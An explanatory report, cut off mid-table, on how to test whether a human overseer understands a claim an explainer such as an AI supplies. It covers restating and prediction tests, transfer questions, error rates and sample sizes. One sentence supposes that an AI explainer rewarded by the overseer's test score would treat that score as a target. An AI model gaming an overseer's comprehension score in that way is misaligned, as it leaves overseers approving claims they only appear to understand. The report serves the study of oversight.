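# How to tell whether a person understands a claim: restating it, predicting with it, and the limits of both tests

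## What a test of understanding is meant to detect

A test of understanding checks whether a person has understood something they were told. Doctors test patients before an operation, teachers test students, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) test people who have just read an explanation of what a model does. Such tests are needed whenever someone has to make a decision but knows less than the party informing them. In this report, the *overseer* is the person who must approve, reject or act on a claim, and the *explainer* is the person or AI system that supplies the claim and its explanation. The *claim* can be a statement, an instruction or an explanation. When the overseer says "I understand", someone has to decide whether to rely on that, such as a hospital, an employer, a regulator or sometimes the overseer.

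A test of understanding is needed because people can be wrong about whether they understand a claim. Students' judgments of their own understanding tend to be inaccurate, according to Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits Henk de Regt with distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and arguing that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave some support to taking people at their word when she wrote that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands", and she held that people can trust this state more than almost any other. Grimm, in *Understanding and Transparency*, quotes her and disagrees. On his account, understanding requires an accurate picture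 of how things depend on one another, and the picture has to come from a reliable source, which is partly a fact about the world outside the person's head. Even if Zagzebski is right that people who understand know that they do, it does not follow that people who say they understand are right.

People usually test understanding in one of two ways. In a *restating test*, the overseer puts the claim in their own words and a judge scores whether the restatement keeps the meaning. In a *prediction test*, the overseer uses the claim to predict what will happen in cases they have not seen. Either score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know.

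### One claim, four answers

Suppose an AI system tells a pharmacist, "Drug A raises the level of drug B by blocking the enzyme that clears B." An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, in this case the one that breaks B down. The pharmacist might respond in any of four ways.

| Response | What the pharmacist says | What is enough to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | "Drug A raises the level of drug B by blocking the enzyme that clears B." | Hearing and memory |
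| Restatement | "Someone on A ends up with more B, because A inhibits the enzyme that removes it." | Synonyms |
| Simple prediction | "If the patient stops taking A, B will fall." | The surface rule "A raises B", run backwards |
| Answer to a transfer question | "In a patient who lacks the enzyme, A makes no difference to B." | The mechanism |

A *transfer question* is a prediction question whose answer follows from the mechanism behind the claim but not from its surface rule. A pharmacist who remembers the claim's wording but otherwise works by the rule "A raises B" gets through the first three rows. Their restatement mentions the enzyme, but they never use that part of the claim. The transfer question in the last row concerns a patient born without the enzyme, who clears B slowly whether or not they take A. Their level of B is already high, and A has nothing to block (assuming A affects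 B by no other route). The surface rule gives the wrong answer here, and the pharmacist might withdraw a useful drug in a failed attempt to lower B.

### Sentence, reason and system

There are three things a person might understand in this example. The first is what the sentence says. To understand that, the pharmacist must know that clearing a drug means removing it from the body, and that A acts on the enzyme and not directly on B. A person can understand what a sentence says even if it is false.

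A person may also understand why B rises, which philosophers call understanding-why. Finally, they may understand the whole system, which here is how a patient's body handles drugs. Philosophers call understanding of a whole subject matter *objectual*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* illustrates it with Jonathan Kvanvig's examples of understanding the presidency or politics.

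Grimm thinks understanding why something happened differs only in degree from understanding a system. Someone who understands why a cup spilled in a coffee shop can pick out the knee that nudged the table as the cause, and leave aside the music and the time of day. Understanding the House of Representatives means grasping many more such dependencies. In both cases the person has something like a causal map, which means being able to anticipate how a change at one point will or will not change the others. A person who merely accepts an expert's word that the map is accurate does not yet understand. This fairly describes an overseer who believes what the AI said about the enzyme but can do nothing with it. To answer the transfer question, the pharmacist has to set one point on the map to "no enzyme" and work out what happens at the others.

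Grimm guesses that how much of a structure a person must have right to count as understanding it depends on the setting. Someone who has 40% of it right may count as understanding it at a cocktail party but not in an exam. If so, no single pass mark is right for every overseer, and whoever sets the mark has to know what the overseer will be approving.

No test of the overseer can show whether the claim is true, or whether its source was right only by luck. Kvanvig imagined a deceiver who invents a story about how a disease progresses, and the story happens to be correct. In his 2003 work, he counted the listener as understanding the disease. Duncan Pritchard and Grimm object that nobody comes to understand the world through lucky deception. The listener would answer any question the same way whichever view is right. A false claim is a more common and more serious problem. If the AI made the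 enzyme up, the pharmacist can still answer every question in the table as the claim implies, and a judge who uses the claim as the answer key will mark every answer correct. The claim's truth needs a separate check.

### Remembering the text and picturing the situation

Psychologists who study reading arrived at a similar division by studying memory. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) described how a reader turns a passage into a connected set of ideas, the *text base*, and then reduces it to a gist. Their 1983 book added the *situation model*, a mental model of the events, people and circumstances that the text is about. The *surface code*, the exact wording, is the level below both. Graesser and Zwaan note that readers mostly keep it only for the clause they are processing.

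For the drug claim, the text base holds a few linked propositions: A raises B's level, A blocks an enzyme, the enzyme clears B, and the blocking causes the rise. The situation model is more like a basin, where B flows in with each dose and drains out through the enzyme, and A partly closes the drain. Only the situation model makes it obvious that A would not raise B's level in someone who lacks the enzyme.

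Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, work through a case of this kind. Their text explains that blood flows from the upper chambers of the heart to the lower ones through valves that open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader can build a correct text base from those sentences, reproduce them by rote, and even say that they are about valves. If the reader does not bring in the layout of the heart's chambers from memory, though, they cannot draw correct inferences about how the heart works. (Kintsch and Rawson add that they are not claiming readers store these levels separately. The terms describe kinds of information.)

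A situation model always draws on prior knowledge, which complicates the transfer question as well as restating. A person can fail because they lack a fact that the claim never contained, such as what it means for a patient to lack an enzyme. Asking the question can also produce the understanding it is supposed to measure. Kintsch and Rawson report that readers typically infer the causes of what they read about but not its consequences, and that many readers will not work out an implication they don't need unless somebody asks. A pharmacist who answers the transfer question correctly has shown that they can work out the implication when prompted, but not that they would think of it when filling a real prescription.

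Wolfe and Bowdle suggest to teachers, as a rule of thumb, that multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in-the-blank questions are often suitable for testing the text base, while essays and short open answers are often suitable for testing the situation model. They allow exceptions, and a restating test is plainly one, since it is open-ended but a person may still be able to pass it by substituting synonyms. Delaying the test helps more than choosing an open-ended format. Memory of the text fades faster than the situation model, and students judge their own comprehension more accurately some time after studying than immediately afterward. By the same reasoning, a judge should learn more from a restatement given the next day than from one given on the spot.

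### A model in the head, or an ability

What would settle whether the pharmacist understands? Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), sort the possible answers into two families. They wrote mainly about what AI systems understand, but they apply the same scheme to people who are trying to understand AI. On *model-based* accounts, understanding is a matter of what a person has inside: the pharmacist understands if they represent the enzyme as standing between A and B. On *ability-based* accounts, understanding consists in performance of the right sort, such as answering questions about what would happen if things were different. The choice decides what a test is. A correct answer is only evidence of an internal model, whereas on the other view performance may be the thing itself. (Chen and colleagues bring out the difference by comparing a look-up table with a formula.)

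Defining understanding as an accurate representation and defining it as an ability both raise problems. A person might have an accurate representation of Newton's law of gravitation but constantly misapply it, and most of us would hesitate to say that they understood it. Anyone who prefers the ability definition must say how far the ability extends beyond the questions the person has been asked.

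Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, defend an extreme form of the ability view for both people and machines. They define a domain as a set of questions, with a probability of drawing each question and a score between 0 and 1 for each answer. An agent understands the domain if its average score reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7, and its chance of giving a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores 0, is negligible, for example below 0.001. "I don't know" is sometimes an acceptable answer. They think it is pointless to look for a deeper fact behind the performance.

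Leyton-Brown and Shoham do not treat a finished test as proof of understanding. Certainty would require asking every question in the domain, so they settle for a random sample and a stated level of confidence. Their rule against ridiculous answers makes the required sample large. A pharmacist would have to answer about 3,000 random questions without a ridiculous reply before an examiner could be 95% confident that the pharmacist's rate of such replies was below one in a thousand. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore suggest asking for explanations, because a good explanation of one answer implies the ability to answer many similar questions.

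The two families therefore differ less in practice than in principle. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers who rely on benchmarks nearly always attribute understanding that extends beyond the benchmark's questions. When an overseer has answered four questions about two drugs, the score is evidence on either account, but the accounts differ on what it is evidence of.

### Counting the errors

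A person can pass a test of understanding without understanding the claim (a *false pass*) or understand the claim and still fail (a *false fail*). Suppose that 60 of 100 overseers understand a claim, and that 90% of them pass the test, along with 30% of the other 40. The test then produces 12 false passes and 6 false fails.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 54 | 6 (false fails) | 60 |
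| Do not understand | 12 (false passes) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 66 who pass, 54 understand, or 82%. An employer who picked an overseer at random without the test would have a 60% chance of getting one who understood, so the test helps, but nearly one in five of those who pass do not understand. In general, if p is the share of people who understand, s the share of those people who pass, and f the share of everyone else who passes, then the share of passers who understand is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

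The result depends heavily on p, which people tend to forget. If only 20 of the 100 understand, as might happen with a harder claim, the same test produces 18 real passes and 24 false ones, so a pass means a 43% chance of understanding. The result also depends on f, which rises with *coaching*, meaning preparation that helps a person pass the test without helping them understand the claim. If f climbs from 30% to 60%, the original 82% drops to 69%. If f reaches 90%, people who don't understand pass as often as people who do, and the employer learns nothing from the result. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI explainer rewarded according to the overseer's score has an incentive to treat that score as a target.

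Which error is worse depends on the job. A false fail leads to an unneeded second explanation, or perhaps the loss of a competent person. For most oversight, a false pass is worse because it puts someone in charge of approving things they only appear to understand, so f is the more important number to ask for.

### Validating a test without a gold standard

To measure f, a researcher would already need to know which overseers understand. A doctor can check how often a quick blood test errs by comparing it with a biopsy, but there is no comparable reference test for understanding. The overseer's own word is unreliable, for the reasons above, and any other way of sorting people into those who understand and those who do not is another test with the same problem.

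Researchers can check whether scores vary as they would if the test measured understanding, which psychologists call construct validation. One way is to teach half the pharmacists the mechanism and the other half only "A raises B", then see whether the test separates them. Another is to compare groups that should already differ in understanding. Kintsch and Rawson describe an experiment of roughly this form, though it studied how readers decide what matters in a text. Beginners in physics rated a sentence as more important when it was worded as a definition than when it was worded as a fact, while people with graduate training rated it the same either way. Researchers can also track whether high scorers go on to make fewer of the mistakes at work that understanding should prevent.

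Just as importantly, the score should not track anything other than understanding. Kintsch and Rawson note that a simple measure of working memory, how many of the final words in a series of sentences a person can recall, reliably predicts results on standard reading comprehension tests. A long, tangled transfer question might therefore mostly measure overseers' memory.

Kintsch and Rawson advise reading researchers to look for converging evidence from several different measures. If an overseer passes two tests with the error rates given above, and the errors on one are unrelated to the errors on the other, the chance that the overseer understands rises from 82% to 93%. But that condition is hard to meet. The pharmacist who works by "A raises B" passes the verbatim test, the restating test and the simple prediction because the same shortcut is enough for all three.

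## Arguments about what restating and predicting can prove

Philosophers have long argued, without testing anyone, about what a test of understanding proves. They object that a person can pass without understanding (a false pass), so passing is not sufficient for understanding, and that a person can understand and still fail (a false fail), so passing is not necessary either. Both objections apply to restating and predicting, but the reasons differ between the two tests.

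### Six abilities

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, often discuss a case in which a fire marshal works out that faulty wiring caused a house fire and tells the homeowner, who tells his young daughter. All three can now correctly say what caused the fire. Most philosophers who write about such cases say the daughter does not understand why the house burned down, because she cannot explain how faulty wiring starts a fire or say what would have prevented this one.

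Alison Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, listed what someone in the daughter's position lacks. Let p be the fact that needs explaining and q the reason for it. On Hills's account, a person who understands why p believes that p and that q is why p, and in the right circumstances can do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in their own words;
3. conclude that p from the information that q;
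4. conclude that p′ from the information that q′, where p′ and q′ resemble p and q but are not the same;
5. give the explanation q when told that p;
6. give the explanation q′ when told that p′.

A restating test checks more or less the second ability, and a prediction test checks the fourth. In the prediction test, the homeowner hears that the house next door has the same wiring and concludes that it may burn too.

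Hills calls the whole set cognitive control. No single item is enough, because people can manage or seem to manage some items through shortcuts that don't cover the whole list. The daughter already has the fifth, since she says "faulty wiring" whenever anyone asks why the house burned. She could seem to have the second by retelling her father's account with some of the words changed. An insurer who has noticed that houses with a certain make of wiring often burn can manage the third and fourth from statistics, without knowing what happens inside the wall. Many people can follow a good lecture but can't reproduce any of it on the way home.

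Lists like this one have led many epistemologists to class understanding as know-how, more like being able to swim than knowing a date. Emily Sullivan disagrees in *Understanding: not know-how*. She accepts that understanding involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, but argues that knowing an ordinary fact involves the same cognitive abilities. Kunihisa Morita replies that knowledge and understanding still differ, because how a person came by a belief affects whether they know it but not whether they understand. An examiner can mostly stay out of this dispute, since Hills and Sullivan would look for much the same abilities. If Morita is right, the examiner can also ignore where the overseer's belief came from and test only what the overseer can now do with it.

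### Guessing the password

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, described how people restate claims they don't understand in a 2007 blog post, *Guessing the Teacher's Password*. When he was young he read in popular physics books that light is waves, and he could say so himself. Later he worked through the wave equation, which describes how waves travel, and realised that he had never known what physicists meant by the word. His other example is a class looking at a metal plate beside a radiator. The side facing away from the radiator is the warmer one, and the teacher asks why. A student remembers that the teacher has lately been using the phrases "heat conduction" and "heat convection", and offers conduction. Yudkowsky does not count this as a hypothesis about the plate. The student is guessing which phrase the teacher wants to hear. (In an earlier post with the same story,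 the teacher had turned the plate round just before the class came in.)

Suppose a student is asked why a metal plate is warmer on the side away from a radiator, and answers "conduction". The student would have said the same if the near side had been warmer. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that a belief should constrain what a person expects to experience, so that some outcomes would surprise them. He imagined a professor who teaches that a certain novelist is a "post-utopian". Asked what that means, a student answers that the novelist's books show "colonial alienation". The student can restate either phrase as the other, but would expect the same things from the novelist's next book if the professor had taught the opposite.

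A judge who checks only whether the restatement keeps the meaning will pass this student. Yudkowsky suggested a harder exercise in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). The speaker restates the claim without using its central term or any short synonym. He applied it to two people who disagree about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. Once neither may say "sound", one says that the tree sends vibrations through the air, the other says that nobody hears anything, and they no longer disagree.

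The same rule makes a restating test harder to pass with synonyms. Suppose the claim is "inflation fell because the central bank raised interest rates", and the judge bans "inflation" and "interest rates". A good answer might be that borrowing became more expensive, so people and firms spent less, and shops could not raise prices as fast. The person had to supply a step about spending that the claim left out. But someone who has memorised the longer version could still pass, and one round of banning would not catch the student of post-utopian novels, who has a second phrase ready. The judge would have to ban "colonial alienation" as well, and keep going until the student runs out of phrases or says something about what is in the books. By then the judge is asking what the student would expect to find on the page, which is a prediction test.

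### Understanding without the words

People can also understand something they can't explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was the cyclist, who stays upright by steering in the direction of the fall, more sharply at lower speeds. Very few cyclists can state this rule, and many would deny following it. Experienced nurses and mechanics also often act correctly on a report that they could not put into other words.

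Chen and colleagues trace the idea that understanding is a matter of use to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his view, a person understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different settings. Giving a definition is only one such use. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding by answers to questions, but they concede that in everyday speech we might say a dog understands a command because it obeys.

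The objection from tacit skill is weaker when what a person has to understand is a claim stated in words. The cyclist can know how to ride without understanding Polanyi's sentence about steering, and may well reject it when they hear it. An overseer is given a claim in words, and usually has to explain their decision to somebody afterwards. Still, some people fail a restating test because they are nervous or working in their second language. Hills's phrase "in the right circumstances" is meant to allow for cases where something interferes with an ability, but an examiner who applied it generously could excuse anyone. It seems fairer to let a person who restates a claim badly show what they would do with it, and to count a correct demonstration in their favour.

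### What if things had been different?

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a good explanation lets people answer "what if things had been different?" questions. According to Chen and colleagues, Woodward thinks people mean this ability when they talk of "seeing" how a system fits together. Grimm describes someone with much the same ability as having a causal map.

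What-if questions require more than ordinary forecasting. A storm often follows when the needle of a barometer falls, and someone who knows only that can forecast storms fairly well. But if a child pushes the needle down with a finger, that person will still forecast a storm. Someone who knows that low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the bad weather will say that the child hasn't changed the weather. These two people would get the same mark on a prediction test that included only cases where nobody had touched the needle.

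*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) uses what-if questions to assess whether people understand a technology, and matches the questions to each person's role. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not know what to do when it breaks down. Similarly, a shipyard owner can know exactly what a vessel is capable of without being able to sail it. It would make sense to ask the driver what happens if they brake hard on ice, and to ask a mechanic what happens if the brake fluid leaks. Neither person's understanding is a weaker form of the other's.

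Henk de Regt, working partly with Dennis Dieks, set a different condition on prediction. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, give it as two criteria. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. The kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as moving molecules, meets this condition for most people who have studied it. They can see without calculating that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

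The ban on calculation matters because a person can calculate without following what they are doing. Someone who gets every answer by feeding values into a program has shown only that the program works. An examiner could apply de Regt's condition by taking away the calculator, allowing a few seconds and asking only whether a quantity would go up, go down or stay the same. Guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so the examiner would need a fair number of questions. The phrase "in a given context" also affects which tools the test should allow. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) notes that on de Regt's account tools such as data visualisation can add to understanding, whether or not they explain anything. An overseer who can see the consequences of a claim with a chart on the screen may therefore lose that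 ability without it, so the test should allow whatever tools they will have at work.

### Good forecasts without understanding

Stephen Toulmin, in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), used the history of astronomy to argue that being able to predict something is not enough for understanding it. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses and the first appearance of the new moon using arithmetical procedures worked out from centuries of records. They had no physical account of why the Moon behaved that way. Greek thinkers in Ionia speculated freely about what the heavenly bodies were but could forecast very little. Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians had great power to forecast but lacked understanding. A Babylonian astronomer would presumably have done very well on a test about next year's eclipses, but could not have used the arithmetic to work out what would happen if the Moon's orbit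 were tilted differently.

Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They think scientists would use it constantly but would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Similarly, if a computer found the best possible material for batteries, chemists would not understand the discovery unless they could use the principles behind it elsewhere without computation.

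Two thought experiments extend this argument to flawless performance. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. The person follows the instructions to put together suitable replies to messages in Chinese, and people outside conclude that whoever is inside understands the language. Searle says they are wrong. Ned Block imagined a machine with almost no instructions and an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. At each turn, it finds one that begins with the conversation so far and gives the next line. Block thought it obvious that such a machine would have no intelligence, however well it talked.

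Critics of Searle have often replied that the room as a whole, including the book, might understand Chinese even if the person inside does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and would still not understand. Philosophers have not settled the matter, but either way the example shows a problem with open-book tests. If an overseer answers using the explainer's notes, the score measures the overseer and the notes together rather than the overseer alone.

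Block's machine would have to store an enormous number of conversations. If a judge could sensibly say any of 1,000 things at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go in 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, ways. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block was arguing about what is possible in principle, so the number does not refute him, but it does matter for designing tests. An explainer can pass by memorizing answers only if there are few enough to memorize, as there are on a fixed 20-question exam they have already seen.

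### The table and the equation

Chen and colleagues illustrate the dispute with two small systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of distances measured for particular times. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one assessment, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the inputs correctly and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air friction, which affected the measurements in LOOK-UP's table.

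Dr Benchmark, an imaginary scientist, concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply than EQUATION because it scored higher. Dr Decode, also imaginary, prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. Someone who thinks understanding is an internal model can agree with Dr Decode, but someone who thinks it is an ability seems to have to choose LOOK-UP, the table.

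The reply is to ask about a new case. Suppose the table covers only whole seconds, giving 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 for three, if friction is small enough to ignore. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer. Chen and colleagues point out that an ability account can therefore also favour EQUATION, provided the ability covers cases that are not in the table.

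A few new cases can reverse the ranking. Suppose LOOK-UP gets 83% of the familiar inputs right and none of the new ones, while EQUATION gets 76% right on both. If a fraction n of the questions are new, LOOK-UP scores 83(1 − n)%, which falls below 76% when n exceeds 7/83, or about 8.4%. On a test of 100 questions, nine new ones are enough to put EQUATION ahead.

However, new cases do more to show whether a person has the rule when they lie well outside the table's range. Questions between the known cases mostly test whether the person can interpolate. Asked about 2.5 seconds, someone with the table could average the distances for two and three seconds and answer 31.9 metres, which is only about 4% too high, and a lenient marker would accept it. But anyone who extends the line from two and three seconds out to ten gets about 216 metres, where the formula gives 490.

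A student can know a rule without understanding why it holds. For example, a student can put any time into d = ½gt² without knowing what g stands for. If the examiner moves the experiment to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, that student will still use 9.8, while one who knows what g means will divide the answer by about six. If the examiner replaces the object with a feather, a student who knows that the formula ignores air resistance will say not to trust it. Asking about new times tests whether a student has the rule or only the table, but testing whether the student understands the mechanism requires a transfer question, like the one about the missing enzyme.

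LOOK-UP's entries came from real falls through air, so on those cases it is more accurate than a formula derived for a vacuum. Scientists often use idealisations such as frictionless planes because they make a system easier to understand, though philosophers disagree about whether the false part contributes anything to that understanding. Either way, a person who reasons from a simplified model can understand more and predict slightly worse. An examiner who ranks overseers by accuracy on familiar cases may therefore misjudge which of them understands more.

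### Understanding where prediction fails

A person may understand a system very well and still be unable to predict it. A physics student can write down the equations for a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, but when it swings widely, its path soon becomes impossible to forecast. Suppose any error in measuring its starting position doubles every second. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend a good forecast by only about ten seconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

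Lawrence and colleagues discuss a related limit, which Stephen Wolfram named computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can know its outcome without simulating it step by step, and some processes that follow very simple laws are irreducible. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why deduction from general laws works less well in biology than in physics. They also note that a mechanical model of the heart may describe blood flow correctly but miss the effects of heart disease, because it leaves out changes in gene expression. Someone who understood that model perfectly would still make wrong predictions about many patients.

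De Regt's criterion gives a good answer to the first of these problems. A physicist who can't say where the double pendulum will be in a minute can still say that two nearly identical releases will soon look quite different, that small swings will stay regular, and that friction will eventually bring it to rest. Someone who didn't understand the theory might well get these qualitative consequences wrong. Asking for the exact position is a bad test of understanding. For the heart model, the remedy is instead to mark the person's answers against what the model implies and check separately whether the model is right.

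Prediction is harder to use as a test for mathematical claims, because they are true whatever happens. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and no experiment would come out differently if a person failed to see why. But one can still ask what the proof implies in a case the person hasn't worked through. The proof multiplies together any finite list of primes, adds one, and shows that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. People often misremember this as a method for making primes. Asking them whether 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 has to be prime can reveal the mistake, since the number is 30,031, or 59 × 509. Someone who followed the proof will say that it need not be prime, without doing the division.

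There may be no way to check a prediction about history. A student who has learned that Britain entered the First World War because Germany invaded Belgium can say what Britain would have done if Germany had left Belgium alone, but nobody can rerun 1914 to find out. Moral claims have the same problem. If a person has learned that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, an examiner can ask about an animal that lived well and was killed painlessly. The answer should differ from that of someone who was told that eating meat is wrong because it takes an animal's life. Hills's fourth ability covers this case as it stands, but the person is predicting what follows from the reason, and a judge has to decide whether they got it right. Prediction normally has an advantage over restating because the answer can be checked against what happens, and most of that advantage is lost with claims like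 these.

### How many questions it takes

If the remedy for shortcuts is new cases, an examiner needs to know how many to use. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the most exact answer. Their definition, which includes a passing grade and a limit on ridiculous answers, starts from a *scope*, the set of questions that makes up the subject. Each question has a probability, which can reflect how common, important or difficult it is. The scope also includes each question's natural rephrasings, so that no one can pass by recognising the wording. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It should be close to zero for 1 + 1 and high for whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science.

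The examiner draws questions at random, so the test score only estimates the score on the whole scope. The table uses Leyton-Brown and Shoham's bounds to show what we can conclude with 95% confidence from a test of a given length.

| Questions asked | If the person averages 90%, their true average is at least | If they give no ridiculous answers, their true rate of them is at most |
|---|---|---|
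| 10 | 55% | 26% |
| 100 | 81% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 0.03% |

A person who averages 90% on ten questions may have a true average not much above 50%, and may give a ridiculous answer one time in four. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore give their procedure three possible results: the person understands, the person does not, or the examiner should draw no conclusion yet. As a rule of thumb, they suggest asking 1,000 questions to judge the average and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers, and they admit that no school test could be so long. If examiners followed this procedure strictly, most tests of overseers would have to end without a conclusion.

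Explanations can shorten the test. Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine a scope in which half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. If the person explains how they multiply, the examiner can work out how they would do on every multiplication question and spend all the remaining questions on literature. If the examiner is judging the average score, each literature question then counts for about as much as four questions drawn from the whole scope. A correct restatement could in principle shorten the test in the same way, since it would stand in for all the predictions that follow from it.

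Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an explanation credit for unasked questions only if it is an unambiguous procedure, such as an equation, a piece of code or a named table. The examiner must also assume that the person really used the procedure and would apply it reliably to every question it covers. Yudkowsky's student with the radiator meets neither condition. "Heat conduction" is not a procedure for getting answers, and the student did not use it to get the answer about the radiator. The examiner has to ask a few more questions to find out whether a restatement deserves credit for the ones left unasked.

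### When a short exam is enough

Teachers often learn a good deal from short exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this can work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the endless possible ways, and do so consistently. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

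Their definition starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible examples and definitions of it. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of strings S such that any f in F that agrees with f\* on every string in S must be f\*. "Minimal" means that removing any string from S would make this false. If someone labels every string in S correctly, their answers rule out every misunderstanding that people might hold.

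An example shows how this works and how it fails. Suppose the examiner shows people three-line poems with different syllable counts and asks whether each is a haiku, taking 5-7-5 as the correct rule.

| What the person thinks a haiku is | Poem A (5-7-5) | Poem B (5-8-5) | Poem C (4-4-4) | Poem D (6-6-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No | No |
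| Any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in all | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If people held only the beliefs in the first three rows, poem B would be a keystone set on its own, because everyone with a wrong idea of a haiku would accept it. Poems A and C would also do as a pair. Now add the person in the last row, who thinks only the total matters. They label A, B and C correctly, and the examiner who relied on those three poems gives a false pass. The exam now needs poem D, together with either A or B. None of the poems changed, only the list of ways to be wrong. (A real exam would need more than two questions in any case, since the definition assumes that people answer from a settled interpretation, and a person who tosses a coin gets B right half the time.)

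Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a common keystone because anyone who can clearly define a haiku has understood what one is. This implies that restating is sufficient evidence of understanding, at least for some concepts. They also mention the objection that we might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until we had seen them apply it a few times. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that students who can define a concept without understanding it are common. Someone who has memorised "five, seven and five syllables" but is hazy about what a syllable is can define a haiku correctly and still misinterpret the definition. A correct definition is a keystone only if there are no such people.

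AI language models have this sort of gap, or had it recently. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the time to produce an example that met the researchers' constraints, and about 40% of the time to edit one as they asked. It was wrong on roughly 28% of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and conclude that an exam designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. They are less thorough about the human side of the comparison, relying on examples of the mistakes and their own judgement to claim that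 people who understood the concepts would not make them.

An exam for human overseers depends on the same assumption. Physics teachers have seen thousands of wrong answers about falling objects, so they know which mistaken beliefs to test for. Nobody has a list of the likely mistakes for a claim that an AI system has just made about a piece of software or a new drug. Coaching makes that list longer. Someone who has memorised the answers to all four poems, and knows nothing else about haiku, holds an interpretation that would rarely occur among people who had just read about the subject. Only a poem they haven't seen can reveal it.

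## Experiments on restating a claim in one's own words

A restating test must be worded so that a person can't pass it just by remembering words. Richard C. Anderson, an educational psychologist, set out rules for this in *How to Construct Achievement Tests to Assess Comprehension* (1972) because he was worried about questions that reuse the wording of the lesson. Anyone who has just heard Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" can say that the slithy toves gyred and gimbled in the wabe without knowing what a tove is.

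Anderson wanted examiners to paraphrase instead. On his definition, two statements are paraphrases if they mean the same thing and share no substantive words (nouns, verbs or modifiers). The pharmacist from the earlier example can answer "What does drug A block?" with "the enzyme that clears B" just by completing the remembered sentence. Anderson's rule would produce a question more like "Why does someone on the first medicine end up with extra amounts of the second in their blood?" The pharmacist has to understand both this question and the claim to connect them.

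A drawback of the rule is that many technical terms have no everyday synonym. A pharmacist who knows what an enzyme is may be confused by the clumsy phrase an examiner uses instead. The rule also doesn't stop the pharmacist from answering a paraphrased question by repeating the claim word for word. A restating test prevents this by requiring new words in the answer too, but then someone has to judge whether they mean the same as the old ones.

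### Four kinds of sentence

Royer, Hastings and Hook (1979), in *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension*, removed the need for the judge by having the examiner write the restatements and the reader decide which are faithful. In the first of two experiments, 21 fifth graders and 33 sixth graders in Illinois read twelve-sentence passages twice. They then marked sixteen test sentences as "old" or "new". A sentence counted as old if it repeated a sentence from the passage or had the same meaning as one, and as new otherwise.

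Each test sentence was one of four types. The table shows a set that Royer and colleagues wrote from a third-grade text about snow, and the share of each type that the children marked correctly when the text was at their class's level.

| Type | Example | Right answer | Fifth graders | Sixth graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "One drift was piled against the garage door." | Old | 89% | 86% |
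| Paraphrase | "One mound blocked the entrance to the garage." | Old | 54% | 62% |
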